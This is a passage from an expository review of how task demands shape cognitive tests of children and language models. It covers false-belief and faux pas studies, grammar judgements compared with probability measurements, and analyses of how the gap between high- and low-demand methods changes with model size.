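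The story also included two practice questions, such as "Where is Emma's apple?", which the children answered by pointing to one of two pictures. This gave them practice with "where" questions without telling them anything about Emma's beliefs. The two-and-a-half-year-olds pointed to the correct container more often than chance, but they failed if they had only one practice question or if the practice questions began with "Which one" instead of "Where".

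Taking the apple away may also have created a shortcut. A child who pointed to the last place the apple had been would be right without considering what Emma believed. The failures after less practice are some evidence against this, because the shortcut was available then too, but a child might need practice before using any strategy. In a stricter version, Ethan would move the apple to the other container before taking it away, so that its last location was not where Emma believed it to be.

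Scott and Roby made an easy false-belief test harder. They told 56 three-year-olds a story about Mia, who put a cookie in a bag and left before a friend moved it to a box. At the end, the children saw one picture of Mia with the bag and one of her with the box, and nobody asked them a question. Half of the children heard a clear final sentence and looked longer at the picture that matched Mia's false belief. The others heard that Mia "quickly runs in to get Grandma's cookie", which could mean that she grabs the wrong container or that she finds the cookie. In this group, only children in the top quarter for verbal ability looked reliably longer at the picture that matched her belief.

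Schneider and colleagues found a similar effect in adults, who watched an actor who was wrong about where a ball was. The adults looked towards where she would search, but not if they also had to listen to a stream of letters. They still had the concept of belief while they listened, which makes it clearer that such failures need not mean the concept is missing.

### Infants' expectations about mistaken people

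*Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes a 2005 experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon that is largely the source of the claim that infants understand false beliefs. Fifteen-month-olds watched an actor leave a toy in one place, and the toy then moved while she could not see it. When she came back, the infants looked longer if she searched where the toy was than if she searched where she had left it. Onishi and Baillargeon inferred that the infants expected her to act on her false belief.

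Researchers disagree about how much understanding this requires. An infant might associate the actor with the toy and the place where they last appeared together, and look longer when the combination changes. Researchers have also reported early success with other measures. In 2007, Southgate, Senju and Csibra found that 25-month-olds looked in advance towards where a mistaken person would reach. *Longer looking to agent with false belief* (Hirshkowitz and Rutherford, 2021) found that infants distinguished a mistaken agent from a well-informed one at seven months but not at six.

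Another experiment tested whether 18-month-olds would help an adult who was trying to open an empty box. If he had not seen his toy being moved to another box, infants tended to open the other box for him, as if they knew what he was looking for. In *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*, Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020) describe a later control in which the adult instead tried to open a third box that had always been empty. He had no particular false belief about that box, but infants still opened the one with the toy. They may have understood only that he wanted the toy.

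### The failed replications

Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, repeated the 2007 experiment as closely as they could with 160 toddlers. Two of the original researchers took part. In trials that required no understanding of false beliefs, only about half of the toddlers looked towards where the person was about to reach. If toddlers don't anticipate an ordinary reach, their looks can't show whether they would take a false belief into account.

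*The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity* (Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues, 2018) also reports two failed attempts to replicate the effect, first with 48 two- to three-year-olds and then with 78 children the same age as those in the original study. Zmyj and colleagues gave a false-belief test based on looking to the same 18-month-olds they tested on the A-not-B task. Only 7 of 22 looked first to the location that matched the actor's belief, no better than chance.

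Wenzel and colleagues examined a test that researchers had expected to be easier for young children because it seemed more like ordinary play. An adult puts two unfamiliar objects into separate boxes and leaves, and a second adult secretly swaps them. The first adult returns, points to a box and asks the child for the "sefo" inside. Since she doesn't know about the swap, she must mean the object now in the other box. In the original study, 17-month-olds mostly chose correctly.

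Wenzel and colleagues repeated the test with 17-month-olds and also tried it with older age groups. They found no evidence that any group except adults showed an understanding of false belief on it. Comparisons with standard spoken tests suggested that the interactive test underestimated children's understanding. One plausible reason is that the child has to ignore a clear pointing gesture and work out what the adult would have meant if she had known about the swap. Sally's story requires neither, so a test with less talking may still be harder.

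The largest study of this kind tested whether people take account of what someone else knows, which is simpler than understanding a false belief. In *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025) tested 521 toddlers and 703 adults in laboratories around the world. The team included researchers with different views on the dispute, among them Baillargeon. Participants watched an animated game of hide-and-seek in which the chaser either knew or did not know where the other character was hiding. Adults' eye movements differed between the two cases, so researchers could use the animation to detect an understanding of what the chaser knew.

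The toddlers' looking did not differ in the predicted way. *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) reports that they looked towards the hiding place in both cases, and more strongly when the chaser did not know where it was. Zimmer, who took part in the project, thinks timing differences between the two versions or the effort of following the game may have affected the result. Other evidence suggests that children of this age can distinguish knowledge from ignorance, so this may be another false negative.

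These results weaken the case for false-belief understanding in infancy more than they support the standard test. Bloom and German's first objection holds as long as some children understand beliefs but fail to show it, and Setoh's two-and-a-half-year-olds may be an example.

### Kosinski's stories for language models

Language models read these tests as text, so they don't have to watch puppets or point. Kosinski (2024) gave false-belief stories to 11 models. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the two kinds he used. In one, an object is moved while a character is away, as in Sally's story. In the other, a container has a misleading label, such as a bag of popcorn marked "chocolate". Sam reads the label but cannot see inside the bag, and the model has to complete sentences about what is in it and what she believes is in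 it.

A model might have seen the classic stories during training. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), Kosinski therefore had a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis write forty new tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it solved eight versions of it, including some in which the character's belief was true, so it could not pass by always choosing the label or the original location. GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds had in earlier studies.

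The scoring rule was demanding because a model had to get all eight versions of a task right to solve it. A model that got each version right 96.5% of the time would solve only about 75% of the tasks if its errors were independent. The children had faced different items and scoring rules, so the comparison with six-year-olds is rough. Kosinski controversially concluded that either theory of mind had emerged in language models or the tests do not measure it in people.

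### Small changes that broke the results

Ullman (2023) changed the test in ways that should make the answer obvious to anyone who understands beliefs. In one version the bag is transparent plastic, so Sam can see the popcorn. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, still answered that she would believe the bag contained chocolate.

Making the bag transparent removes a shortcut. A model that had learned to connect a misleading label with a mistaken character would pass the original story and fail this one. But the change also adds a demand, because the model must infer from the word "transparent" that Sam can see the contents. Asking the model whether Sam can see the popcorn could help separate these two explanations for a failure. If it answers that she can, but still predicts that she believes the bag contains chocolate, it has failed to connect seeing with believing, which is part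 of theory of mind. If it answers that she can't, the problem may be a gap in its knowledge about transparent plastic.

Other changes are easier to interpret. If the question asks where *Anne* thinks the marble is, the correct answer is the box, since she put it there. A model that always answers with the original location will now fail, even though the story hasn't become longer or more complicated. The only extra requirement is to identify which character the question is about, which is hard to call irrelevant to a test of people's beliefs.

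Some wording can cause mistakes by making an irrelevant detail seem important. In an example that Hu and colleagues take from another test set, a hard drive contains audio files but "confusingly" has a label saying "video files". An engineer reads the label after her boss tells her to ignore it. Readers generally assume that writers mention things for a reason, so they may think the label influences the engineer because the story stresses it. A child who watches the scene acted out can disregard the label more easily.

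A model can also pass a false-belief test by using general knowledge instead of tracking beliefs. Hu and colleagues imagine that Anne leaves a fork in the kitchen and Sally moves it to the bedroom. A model could correctly predict that Anne will look in the kitchen just because forks are usually in kitchens. Swapping the two rooms would remove this shortcut without making the story longer, although a fork that starts in the bedroom is a little odd.

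Ullman assumed that people would handle his changes easily. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024) tested this with 757 people in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*. The GPT models did badly on the altered stories, as Ullman had found, but people also failed half of the altered versions. The models still did significantly worse than people, so the stories' difficulty for people does not account for all the models' errors. However, failing one of these stories does not by itself show that a model lacks something every person has.

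### The faux pas test

Strachan and colleagues also gave models and people a wider set of tests in 2023. Both scored almost perfectly on ordinary false-belief stories. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on tests of hints, irony and stories about misleading remarks, but did worse than people on the faux pas test.

In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa says they are horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 identified the remark as hurtful to Jill, but usually answered that the story did not make clear whether Lisa knew. The GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only 2 of 349 responses.

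The researchers considered three explanations. The models might be unable to infer what Lisa knew, might generate several possibilities without ranking them, or might identify the most likely one but not commit to it. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers asked the models whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know. GPT-4 then answered every item correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved, but still failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9% of items.

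The new question removed the demand to state something that was not explicit in the story. But "more likely that she didn't know" was the right answer for every story, so a model that always assumed ignorance would get a perfect score. Such a bias could explain why Meta's LLaMA2-70B had outscored people on the original test.

To test for this bias, the researchers wrote six new stories in three versions each. One version contained a faux pas, one gave no hint about what the speaker knew, and one implied that the speaker did know. People, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 changed their answers in the right direction across the three versions. LLaMA2-70B did not distinguish the neutral version from the one that implied knowledge, so its high score on the original test was probably misleading.

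People and models also answered whether someone in the same stories had said something they should not have. The table shows how often each group said yes.

| | Faux pas | Neutral | Knowledge implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 15% | 28% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% | 71% | 88% |
| LLaMA2-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-4 distinguished between the versions of the stories about as well as people did, while LLaMA2-70B gave the same answer every time. If the researchers had used only the faux pas versions, they would have missed this difference, and all three models would have looked better than people.

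Strachan and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 had made the inference but was too cautious to state it. They suggested that training to avoid unsupported claims was responsible, though they could not inspect that training. Whether it was fair to count the original answer as a failure depends on the purpose of the test. The model could evidently make the inference, but people use theory of mind to settle on an interpretation and act on it. An assistant that says what Lisa probably knew only in response to a specially worded question may be less useful in conversation than one would expect from its score on the revised test. On the other hand, "it is unclear" is a reasonable answer to the original question if it is read literally.

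### Matching behaviour or matching computation

Hu and colleagues, who include Ullman, think much of the disagreement comes from two definitions of theory of mind. The first requires a model to give the same answers as people about what others think. The second requires it to reach those answers by the same kind of computation as people. Studies that credit models with theory of mind mostly use the first definition, and studies that deny it mostly use the second, so both can be right about the same model.

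They compare this with multiplication. A program that looks up answers in a table may give the same products as a person, but it doesn't multiply as people do. Its makers can raise its score by adding the correct answer to the table each time it gets a problem wrong, without changing its method. Something similar can happen if a company trains a model on the stories it failed. Researchers who test commercial models often can't tell whether this has happened, so Hu and colleagues recommend testing models that anyone can download and that don't change between tests.

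Hu and colleagues favour tests of the underlying computation, such as showing a system one kind of situation and then checking whether it applies the same principle to a different one. Altered stories can serve this purpose too. But as models improve, the stories they still fail on will tend to be longer and more complicated, with more characters to track or unfamiliar words. Such a test may measure how well a model handles complicated text. They therefore want researchers to list the auxiliary demands of each test, add controls for them and measure how people actually perform on it.

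Psychologists do not agree on how people work out what others think. People may use something like a theory of how minds produce actions, imagine themselves in the other person's place, or read mental states fairly directly from what they see. Until researchers know how people do this, a test cannot establish that a model does it the same way. Tests can already rule out particular shortcuts, though this is a more modest result.

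Hu and colleagues accept that the strictest tests are sometimes appropriate. A company building a model for people who could be harmed emotionally or physically should care whether the model understands them in messy situations, whatever the cause of its failures.

It is sometimes unclear whether a harder question requires more of the ability being tested or only more memory. Second-order questions are about what one person thinks another person thinks, and researchers can add further layers. Each layer requires more reasoning about minds, which the test is meant to measure, but also more tracking of names and clauses, which is an auxiliary demand. Hu and colleagues cite one study in which models did worse as layers were added and another in which GPT-4 outperformed people at six layers. A matched question about six nested facts that don't involve minds would help separate the two demands.

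### Models of 2025 and 2026

The results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2 are now historical, and later work has used larger sets of tests and models. *CogToM* (2026), a benchmark based on psychological tasks, has separate tests for beliefs about contents, locations and other people's beliefs. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott and colleagues tested 41 models with public weights from five families. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) reports that Trott and colleagues found that larger models were more sensitive to what a character knows, but that statistical patterns in language did not fully explain this sensitivity in people.

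*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* examines models' internals, which is closer to what Hu and colleagues asked for. It reports that models use the same internal "slot" for answers about reality and about someone's belief, and distinguish the two by how they route information to it. They also reuse this slot for beliefs about beliefs. Such findings can show that a model does more than match labels to answers, but not that people do the same thing.

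Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, replaced stories with games in which a player has to anticipate an opponent. In one game, the player was an employee who chose whether to work or shirk while an employer chose whether to inspect. A program played the employer, adapting to the player and anticipating the player's expectations. In 2025, GPT-5 earned about as much as people did, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 earned less. In a version of rock-paper-scissors with opponents of varying sophistication, GPT-5 did better than people.

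People had three or four seconds to choose and had to remember earlier rounds, while the models' prompts contained a record of past choices. People might have done better with a written record and more time, so GPT-5's advantage may partly reflect the demands the task placed on human memory and speed.

The researchers also tried a prompt that had models predict the opponent's next move before choosing their own. It raised the average payoff of all three weaker models, from 18.5 to 27.8 for GPT-4.1, from 18.0 to 25.1 for DeepSeek, and from 14.2 to 22.4 for Gemini. With this help, GPT-4.1 did about as well as people. The prompt may have removed a demand by reminding models to use an ability they already had. But it also supplied part of the strategy, since much of the game is meant to test whether players think about what their opponent will do.

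GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse, so accurate predictions cannot explain why DeepSeek and Gemini earned more with the prompt. Across the groups, players who changed their choices more often tended to earn more. The prompt may therefore have helped these two models partly by making them less predictable to the employer.

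## Grammar tests: asking a model or reading its probabilities

Tests based on stories and games depend on what a model writes. A grammar test can use either the model's written answers or the probabilities it computes for each word. The two methods often give different results for the same model, and researchers disagree about which one measures knowledge of grammar.

### Two ways to test one pair of sentences

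"Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the feature under test, here whether the verb agrees with its subject. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used this pair to illustrate two methods. In the first, the tester numbers the sentences, asks the model which is better English and tells it to reply with 1 or 2. Hu and Levy call this a metalinguistic judgement because the model must make a statement about language. In the second, the direct method, the tester asks nothing and compares the probabilities the model gives the two sentences. The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher probability.

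Suppose that after "Every child" a model gives "has" a probability of 4% and "have" 0.5%, and that it gives "studied" the same probability after either verb. The grammatical sentence is then eight times as probable as the ungrammatical one. Both are very improbable, since a text could say many other things about a child, but only the ratio matters. Testers compare sentences within a pair because probability also falls with each extra word and with rarer words, so a long correct sentence is often less probable than a short faulty one.

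A model may give "has" a higher probability than "have" after "Every child" even if it can't handle the extra demands of an explicit question about grammar. Hu and Levy compared asking models with reading their probabilities, using six models, four tasks and three wordings of each explicit question. Reading probabilities generally gave similar or better scores. The models' answers agreed less closely with their probabilities as the questions became less like plain word prediction.

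Hu and Levy's simplest task gives the clearest evidence that the question itself adds a task demand. The tester gives the model the start of a sentence and asks which word is most likely to come next. The model's own probabilities already contain the answer, so any difference between them and its response must come from the question. They concluded that failing explicit questions is not conclusive evidence that a model hasn't learned a rule of grammar.

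### Dentella's 2,400 answers

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, asked three OpenAI models an explicit question: "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" The models were two versions of GPT-3, which they called davinci2 and davinci3, and the February 2023 version of ChatGPT. The test covered eight grammatical phenomena, such as the order of adjectives, with five grammatical and five ungrammatical sentences for each. They asked each model about every sentence ten times, which produced 2,400 answers in total.

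Only 57.2% of the answers were correct, and 74.7% were "yes". Because half of the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy and overall share of "yes" answers determine how often it answered "yes" to grammatical and to ungrammatical sentences. The last two columns below show these calculated rates.

| Model | Correct | Yes, all sentences | Yes, grammatical | Yes, ungrammatical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
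| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 51% |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 84% |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 68% |

All three models answered yes more often for grammatical sentences than for ungrammatical ones, but the differences were small. A strong bias towards yes can hide sensitivity to grammar, because a model may answer yes even for a sentence to which it assigns a low probability.

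Dentella and colleagues also tested 80 native English speakers, who pressed one key for "correct" and another for "not correct". People were far more accurate than the models on ungrammatical sentences, but the difference on grammatical ones was not significant. The models were also inconsistent, and on average 1.8 of a model's ten answers to the same sentence contradicted its more frequent answer. People became more accurate and consistent as sentences recurred, but the models did not generally improve.

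The inconsistency did not explain the models' low accuracy. When Dentella and colleagues counted only each model's more frequent answer to each sentence, the share of yes answers rose to 85%. They concluded that the models had not learned the relevant rules and lacked human-like language abilities.

They expected critics to say that the models had not understood the task. They replied that the models had not displayed an error message or said they couldn't do it. This is weak evidence, since a model that misinterprets a question will often answer it anyway. They also argued that if critics can dismiss any test that works for people as unsuitable for models, no test can refute the claim that models have human-like language. This argument is better, but critics can answer it by removing a suspected demand and retesting the models.

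### The same sentences in minimal pairs

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) wrote a partner for each of Dentella's sentences that differed only in the feature under test, then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two. The models scored at or near the maximum on every phenomenon except center embedding, in which one clause sits inside another.

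One of the center-embedded sentences begins "The trophy that the athlete who the restaurant had hired as a spokesman" and ends "was stolen later". It is ungrammatical because it has no verb for what the athlete did with the trophy. People found these sentences hard too and judged only 47.1% of them correctly.

People were also more likely to call a sentence grammatical when a model gave it a higher probability relative to its partner. The correlation was 0.74 for davinci2 and 0.67 for davinci3, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

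Hu and colleagues also questioned the answer key. For example, Dentella and colleagues had counted "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of participants accepted it. They had also counted singular "themselves" as an error, although some speakers use it. Some answers marked wrong may therefore reflect differences between speakers rather than mistakes.

The people and the models had also done slightly different tasks, because people chose between two keys while the models' answers were unrestricted. Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as the people, to answer C for correct or N for not correct. The bias towards yes disappeared in every model except davinci2. The two GPT-3 models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people, even when scored with Dentella's answer key.

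The results for davinci3 are good evidence of a task demand, because the same model did badly on explicit questions and well when researchers read its probabilities. However, Hu and colleagues had both removed the question and replaced single sentences with pairs. A bias towards yes cannot affect a choice between two sentences, and Hu and Levy had already found that pairs revealed more of a model's ability than single sentences did. Asking davinci3 explicitly about the same pairs would separate the effects of the two changes.

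### Whether people and models took the same test

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) summarizes later replies by Dentella, Leivada and their colleagues. They argue that comparing probabilities is unfair because researchers have no equivalent measurement for people. They also argue that a sentence either breaks a rule or doesn't, so giving a sentence a higher probability than a worse one does not show that a model can identify whether either is grammatical. The paper responds that comparing the sentences in a pair still reveals whether a model is sensitive to a particular rule, and that the size of the difference in probability matches human judgements.

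These positions partly concern different issues. To find out whether models judge sentences as people do, a researcher should give both the same question. The version with C and N comes close to this, and the older models failed it while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 succeeded. A researcher who wants to know whether a model has learned a rule doesn't need a human comparison, and if the model handles questions badly, its probabilities are more informative than its answers.

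Explicit questions can produce good results, even with early models. *Language Models as Models of Language* describes a study in which Ambridge and Blything asked GPT-3 to rate English causative sentences on a five-point scale. Its ratings correlated very highly with adults' ratings. The scale may have helped by allowing intermediate answers, and the study covered only one kind of sentence.

### Practice on nested sentences

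Even a test that reads probabilities can be unfair if people receive more preparation than the models. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) studied Italian sentences with one clause inside another. A similar English sentence begins "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are". The inner verb, "holds", has to agree with "man", although the nearest noun and the main subject are both plural.

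The study tested 61 students and a recurrent network, an older type of language model. When the inner and main subjects differed in number, the network did worse than chance on the inner verb, usually giving it the number of the main subject. People did better than chance, but only marginally (p = 0.028, meaning that guessing would produce a result at least this strong about 3% of the time).

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, repeated the test in English with four sizes of GPT-2, an early model of the type now in general use. GPT-2 made almost no errors when the inner subject and verb were adjacent, as in "the man holds". Adding three words between them, such as "near the cabinets", brought its accuracy below chance when the inner subject was singular and the other two nouns were plural.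 The researchers concluded that models of this type are weak at processing nested structure. They didn't test people, so the contrast with humans relied on the Italian results.

The people in the Italian experiment received instructions and completed 40 practice trials at the start of each of two sessions. They also learned after every answer whether it was correct. GPT-2 received only the beginning of each test sentence, with no examples or explanation.

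Andrew Lampinen (2023) gave the model Chinchilla several example sentences before each test sentence to make its conditions more similar to those of the human participants. *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that Chinchilla then did better than people even in the hardest conditions. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that people seemed to score near chance on the first few difficult sentences they saw, even after practice. Millière and Rathkopf add that models given examples also did well on sentences with deeper nesting than any in the human experiment.

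Chinchilla's success was probably not due to size alone, since *Language Models as Models of Language* reports that GPT-3, which is much larger than GPT-2, also failed to exceed chance in the same condition without examples. However, besides making the task clear, the examples may have taught Chinchilla a pattern, such as matching the inner verb to the second noun without analysing the clauses. People could learn the same pattern from practice and feedback, so giving examples to both models and people is fairer, even if neither score then measures only prior knowledge.

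Other differences put people at a disadvantage. They saw one word every half second and couldn't reread the sentence, whereas a model can use all the preceding words. They also had to look for several kinds of error, while the model had to favour one of two verb forms. Lampinen's results show that a model can handle these sentences when given examples, but they are weaker evidence that it handles them better than people would under equal conditions.

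### Thirteen models and four abilities

These disputes concern whether particular models failed because of task demands. Hu and Frank asked whether such demands hurt less capable models more, as they often seem to do with younger children. They tested 13 base models, which had been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models came from five families (Pythia, OLMo, Gemma, Llama-2 and Mistral) and had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network.

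Hu and Frank compared a high-demand and a low-demand method for each of four abilities.

| Ability | High-demand method | Low-demand method |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits | Choose from a fixed set of answers |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer to a trick question | Choose the correct or the tempting answer |
| Word prediction | Predict the final word after an explicit question | Predict it directly from the text |
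| Grammar | Say which of two sentences is better | Compare the sentences' probabilities |

The analogical reasoning test used grids of digits. In one example, the first row is [5 9 3] [8 9 2] [1 9 7], the second is [8 4 7] [1 4 3] [5 4 2], and the third is [1 2 2] [5 2 7] followed by a gap. The middle digit stays the same within a row. Each row uses the same three first digits and the same three last digits in a different order, so the missing entry is [8 2 3]. In the forced-choice version, the researchers compared the probabilities of the listed answers, so the model did not have to write anything.

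The word prediction test used passages whose last word depends on the wider context. In one passage, the narrator enjoys toast, fruit and cold water under a tree, which "almost made up for the lack of" coffee, the word to be predicted. The score was the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word.

The grammar test included 650 minimal pairs from BLiMP, a standard collection, and the pairs that Hu and colleagues had based on Dentella's sentences. Hu and Frank asked the explicit question about each pair twice, reversing the order of the sentences, so a model that always answered "1" would score 50%. Both methods used the same pairs, which made the comparison fairer than comparing results on single sentences with results on pairs.

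### The regression and its results

The low-demand methods generally produced higher scores, and the gap tended to be smaller in larger models. To test this trend, Hu and Frank used a regression, a formula fitted to the data. For the three abilities scored as right or wrong, its main part can be written as:

log odds of a correct answer = a + b × size + c × demand + d × size × demand

If demand is 0 for the low-demand method and 1 for the high-demand method, the effect of the extra demand is c + d × size. If c is −2 and d is 0.02 per billion parameters, the extra demand lowers the log odds by 1.8 for a model with 10 billion parameters and by 0.6 for one with 70 billion. The term with d is called the interaction, and researchers test it to see whether the gap between the methods changes with size by more than chance would explain. The researchers also let all four numbers differ between model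 families. For word prediction, they used the same formula with the log probability of the correct word.

They ran a similar test on OLMo 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 10 versions saved at different points in its training. In this test, they replaced size with the logarithm of the number of training steps. The table gives the results for the interactions.

| Ability | Size, 13 models | Training, OLMo 7B |
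|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | z = 2.63, p = 0.009 | z = 2.64, p = 0.008 |
| Reflective reasoning | not significant | not tested |
| Word prediction | t = 7.65, p = 0.005 | t = 24.41, p < 0.0001 |
| Grammar | z = 2.00, p = 0.046 | not tested |

The evidence that the gap shrinks with size is fairly strong for analogies and word prediction. For grammar, it only just passes the usual threshold of p = 0.05, and five families are a small sample to generalize from.

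The training results compare a model with earlier versions of itself, so differences between model families can't explain them. OLMo's direct word predictions improved quickly and then levelled off, while its predictions after an explicit question kept improving. Hu and Frank left out the other two abilities because even the fully trained OLMo did badly on the high-demand versions.

The Pythia models did not fit the general pattern, because their demand gap was about the same at every size on the two reasoning tests and the grammar test. Hu and Frank suggest this may be because Pythia models were trained on far fewer tokens, 207 billion compared with at least 2 trillion for the other families whose figures are known. On the grammar test, the gap was also fairly flat for the OLMo models. Neither family scored much above 50% on the explicit questions, and their scores did not change with size.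 Models this close to guessing may have to improve a lot before they can answer the questions at all, so their gap might start to shrink only at larger sizes.

### Percentage points or log odds

The gap between a model's scores with and without a task demand can shrink or grow with model size, depending on the scale used to measure it. Suppose removing the demand raises a small model's score from 60% to 80% and a large model's from 90% to 97%. The large model's gap is smaller in percentage points (7 compared with 20) but larger in log odds (1.28 compared with 0.98).

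A model that scores 95% on the high-demand version can gain at most 5 percentage points on the low-demand version. The gap between the two versions, measured in percentage points, must therefore shrink as models approach a perfect score, even if the demand affects them as much as before. Log odds have no such upper limit, so Hu and Frank set themselves a harder test by looking for a gap that shrinks in log odds.

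Log odds are still not a neutral scale. On this scale, a demand harms two models equally if it divides their odds of success by the same number, but some demands don't affect odds that way. Suppose an awkward format makes every model lose one in five of its correct answers. A model that would otherwise score 60% gets 48%, and one that would score 95% gets 76%. Both lose the same proportion of their correct answers, but log odds fall by 0.49 for the weaker model and 1.79 for the stronger one.

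The word prediction results have a similar problem. If removing the question raises a small model's probability for the correct word from 1% to 10%, and a large model's from 40% to 80%, the small model gains less in percentage points but more in log probability, because its probability increased tenfold while the large model's only doubled.

Log odds also become infinite when a model gets everything right or everything wrong. This happened with the smallest Pythia model on reflective reasoning, so Hu and Frank had to leave it out of that graph. Reporting the raw scores and the gap on more than one scale would let readers see whether the conclusion depends on the scale. If the gap shrinks in both percentage points and log odds, the result is more convincing.

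### Whether probabilities measure knowledge of grammar

Hu and Levy suggest that a model's probabilities may correspond to its competence, and that its answers to questions may correspond to its performance. The main reason to think so is that language models are trained to predict text. If a model has learned that singular subjects take singular verbs, this should affect its predictions whether or not it can answer questions about grammar. Millière and Rathkopf agree that explicit judgement is an auxiliary demand, because keeping track of grammar is conceptually separate from making statements about it.

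The probability a model gives a sentence depends on how common or plausible the sentence is, as well as on its grammar. A model should give "The archer released the arrow" a higher probability than "The archer released the interview", though both are grammatical. Dentella and colleagues cite Chomsky's argument that whether a sentence is grammatical cannot depend on how likely anyone is to say it. Minimal pairs reduce this problem by keeping most of the words the same, but one verb form may still be more common than the other in similar contexts.

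Researchers can test whether a model relies on familiar combinations of words by giving it sentences that are grammatical but meaningless. According to *Language Models as Models of Language*, Gulordava and colleagues made such sentences by replacing the content words of test sentences with random words of the same grammatical type. Recurrent networks were only slightly less accurate on the nonsense than on the originals, so they could not have relied mainly on familiar combinations.

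A pair also shows only which sentence the model gives a higher probability. If one sentence has a log probability of −20 and the other −22, the first could still be ungrammatical. People can usually reject a bad sentence without seeing a better one. If the target ability is recognizing errors in single sentences, a test with pairs leaves out part of it, a problem Messick would call construct underrepresentation.

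A company that wants a model to check essays for errors needs it to judge sentences explicitly, so a high score from probabilities alone would be little help. But Dentella and colleagues concluded more broadly that the models had not learned the rules at all. They expected a system trained on word sequences to predict which words can go together, and comparing probabilities tests that expectation more directly than asking for a yes or no. Evidence from Hu and colleagues suggests that the models had learned much more grammar than their answers showed.

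### Whether forced choice makes success too easy

Choosing from a list of answers may also raise scores by letting models guess. A model with no relevant ability would get 50% on a test with two options by guessing, but it might get only 1% if it had to write the answer itself. The gap would be 4.6 in log odds, even though the model had no hidden ability. A strong model that scored 95% and 90% on the two tests would have a gap of only 0.7. The gap would shrink as ability increased just because guessing helps weak models more.

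Guessing is a serious concern for Hu and Frank's two reasoning tests because they calculated the gap from raw accuracy. It is less of a problem in their grammar test because both methods offered two options. It doesn't affect their word prediction test, which used no list of options.

The reflective reasoning test shows another possible problem. In one question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The tempting answer for the coat's price is $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. A model passed the forced-choice version if it gave the correct answer a higher average log probability per token than the tempting one.

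Larger models strongly preferred the tempting answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct answers, but preferred unusual answers even more. The small models may have avoided the tempting answers simply because they had not learned enough to give them a high probability, which is more plausible than their being better at reflection. If so, their success on the forced-choice test was a false positive.

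When answers differ in length, the scoring method can also change which one ranks higher. Suppose one answer has two tokens with probabilities of 30% each, and another has four tokens with probabilities of 50% each. The first has the higher total probability, at 9% compared with about 6%, but the second has the higher average per token. Hu and Frank used total log probability for the digit grids and the average for the trick questions, whose answers varied in length.

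Forced choice isn't always easier than writing an answer. Hu and Frank cite a study by West and colleagues (2024) in which models generally did better when they wrote answers than when they chose between them. Hu and Frank suggest that this was because the study included wrong options designed to be hard to reject. The result shows that the difficulty of forced choice depends on the options; for example, an exam question about the capital of Australia is harder with Sydney on the list than with Paris.

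### Models trained to follow instructions

Companies usually train chat models further to follow instructions, which should make explicit questions less of an obstacle. The success of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on Dentella's sentences fits this explanation, but these models also differed from the older ones in other ways. Instruction training at the time had not made the two methods equivalent. Some of the models Hu and Levy tested had received it, and they still generally did no better on explicit questions than when the researchers read their probabilities.

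Hu and Frank tested only base models, so their results don't show how large the gap is in chat models. A better test would use both methods on the same model before and after instruction training. This training also changes the probabilities, so researchers could not assume that it affects only the model's ability to answer questions.

Researchers often can't run this test on commercial models. Hu and Levy had to leave out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities. Shortly before their paper was accepted, OpenAI also removed users' ability to get the probability of any token they chose from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Researchers can avoid this problem by using models with public weights.

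*Explain-then-Process* (2025) uses "grammar prompting" to improve models' judgements of whether sentences are acceptable. If such a prompt states the rule being tested, it may supply part of the ability the test is meant to measure, as well as making the task clearer. *Language in Vivo vs. in Silico* (2024) argues that larger models still don't understand language as well as people do. This claim covers more than grammar, because a model could prefer the grammatical sentence in every minimal pair and still misunderstand what the sentences mean.

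## Analogy and grid puzzles: are counting and seeing part of the test?

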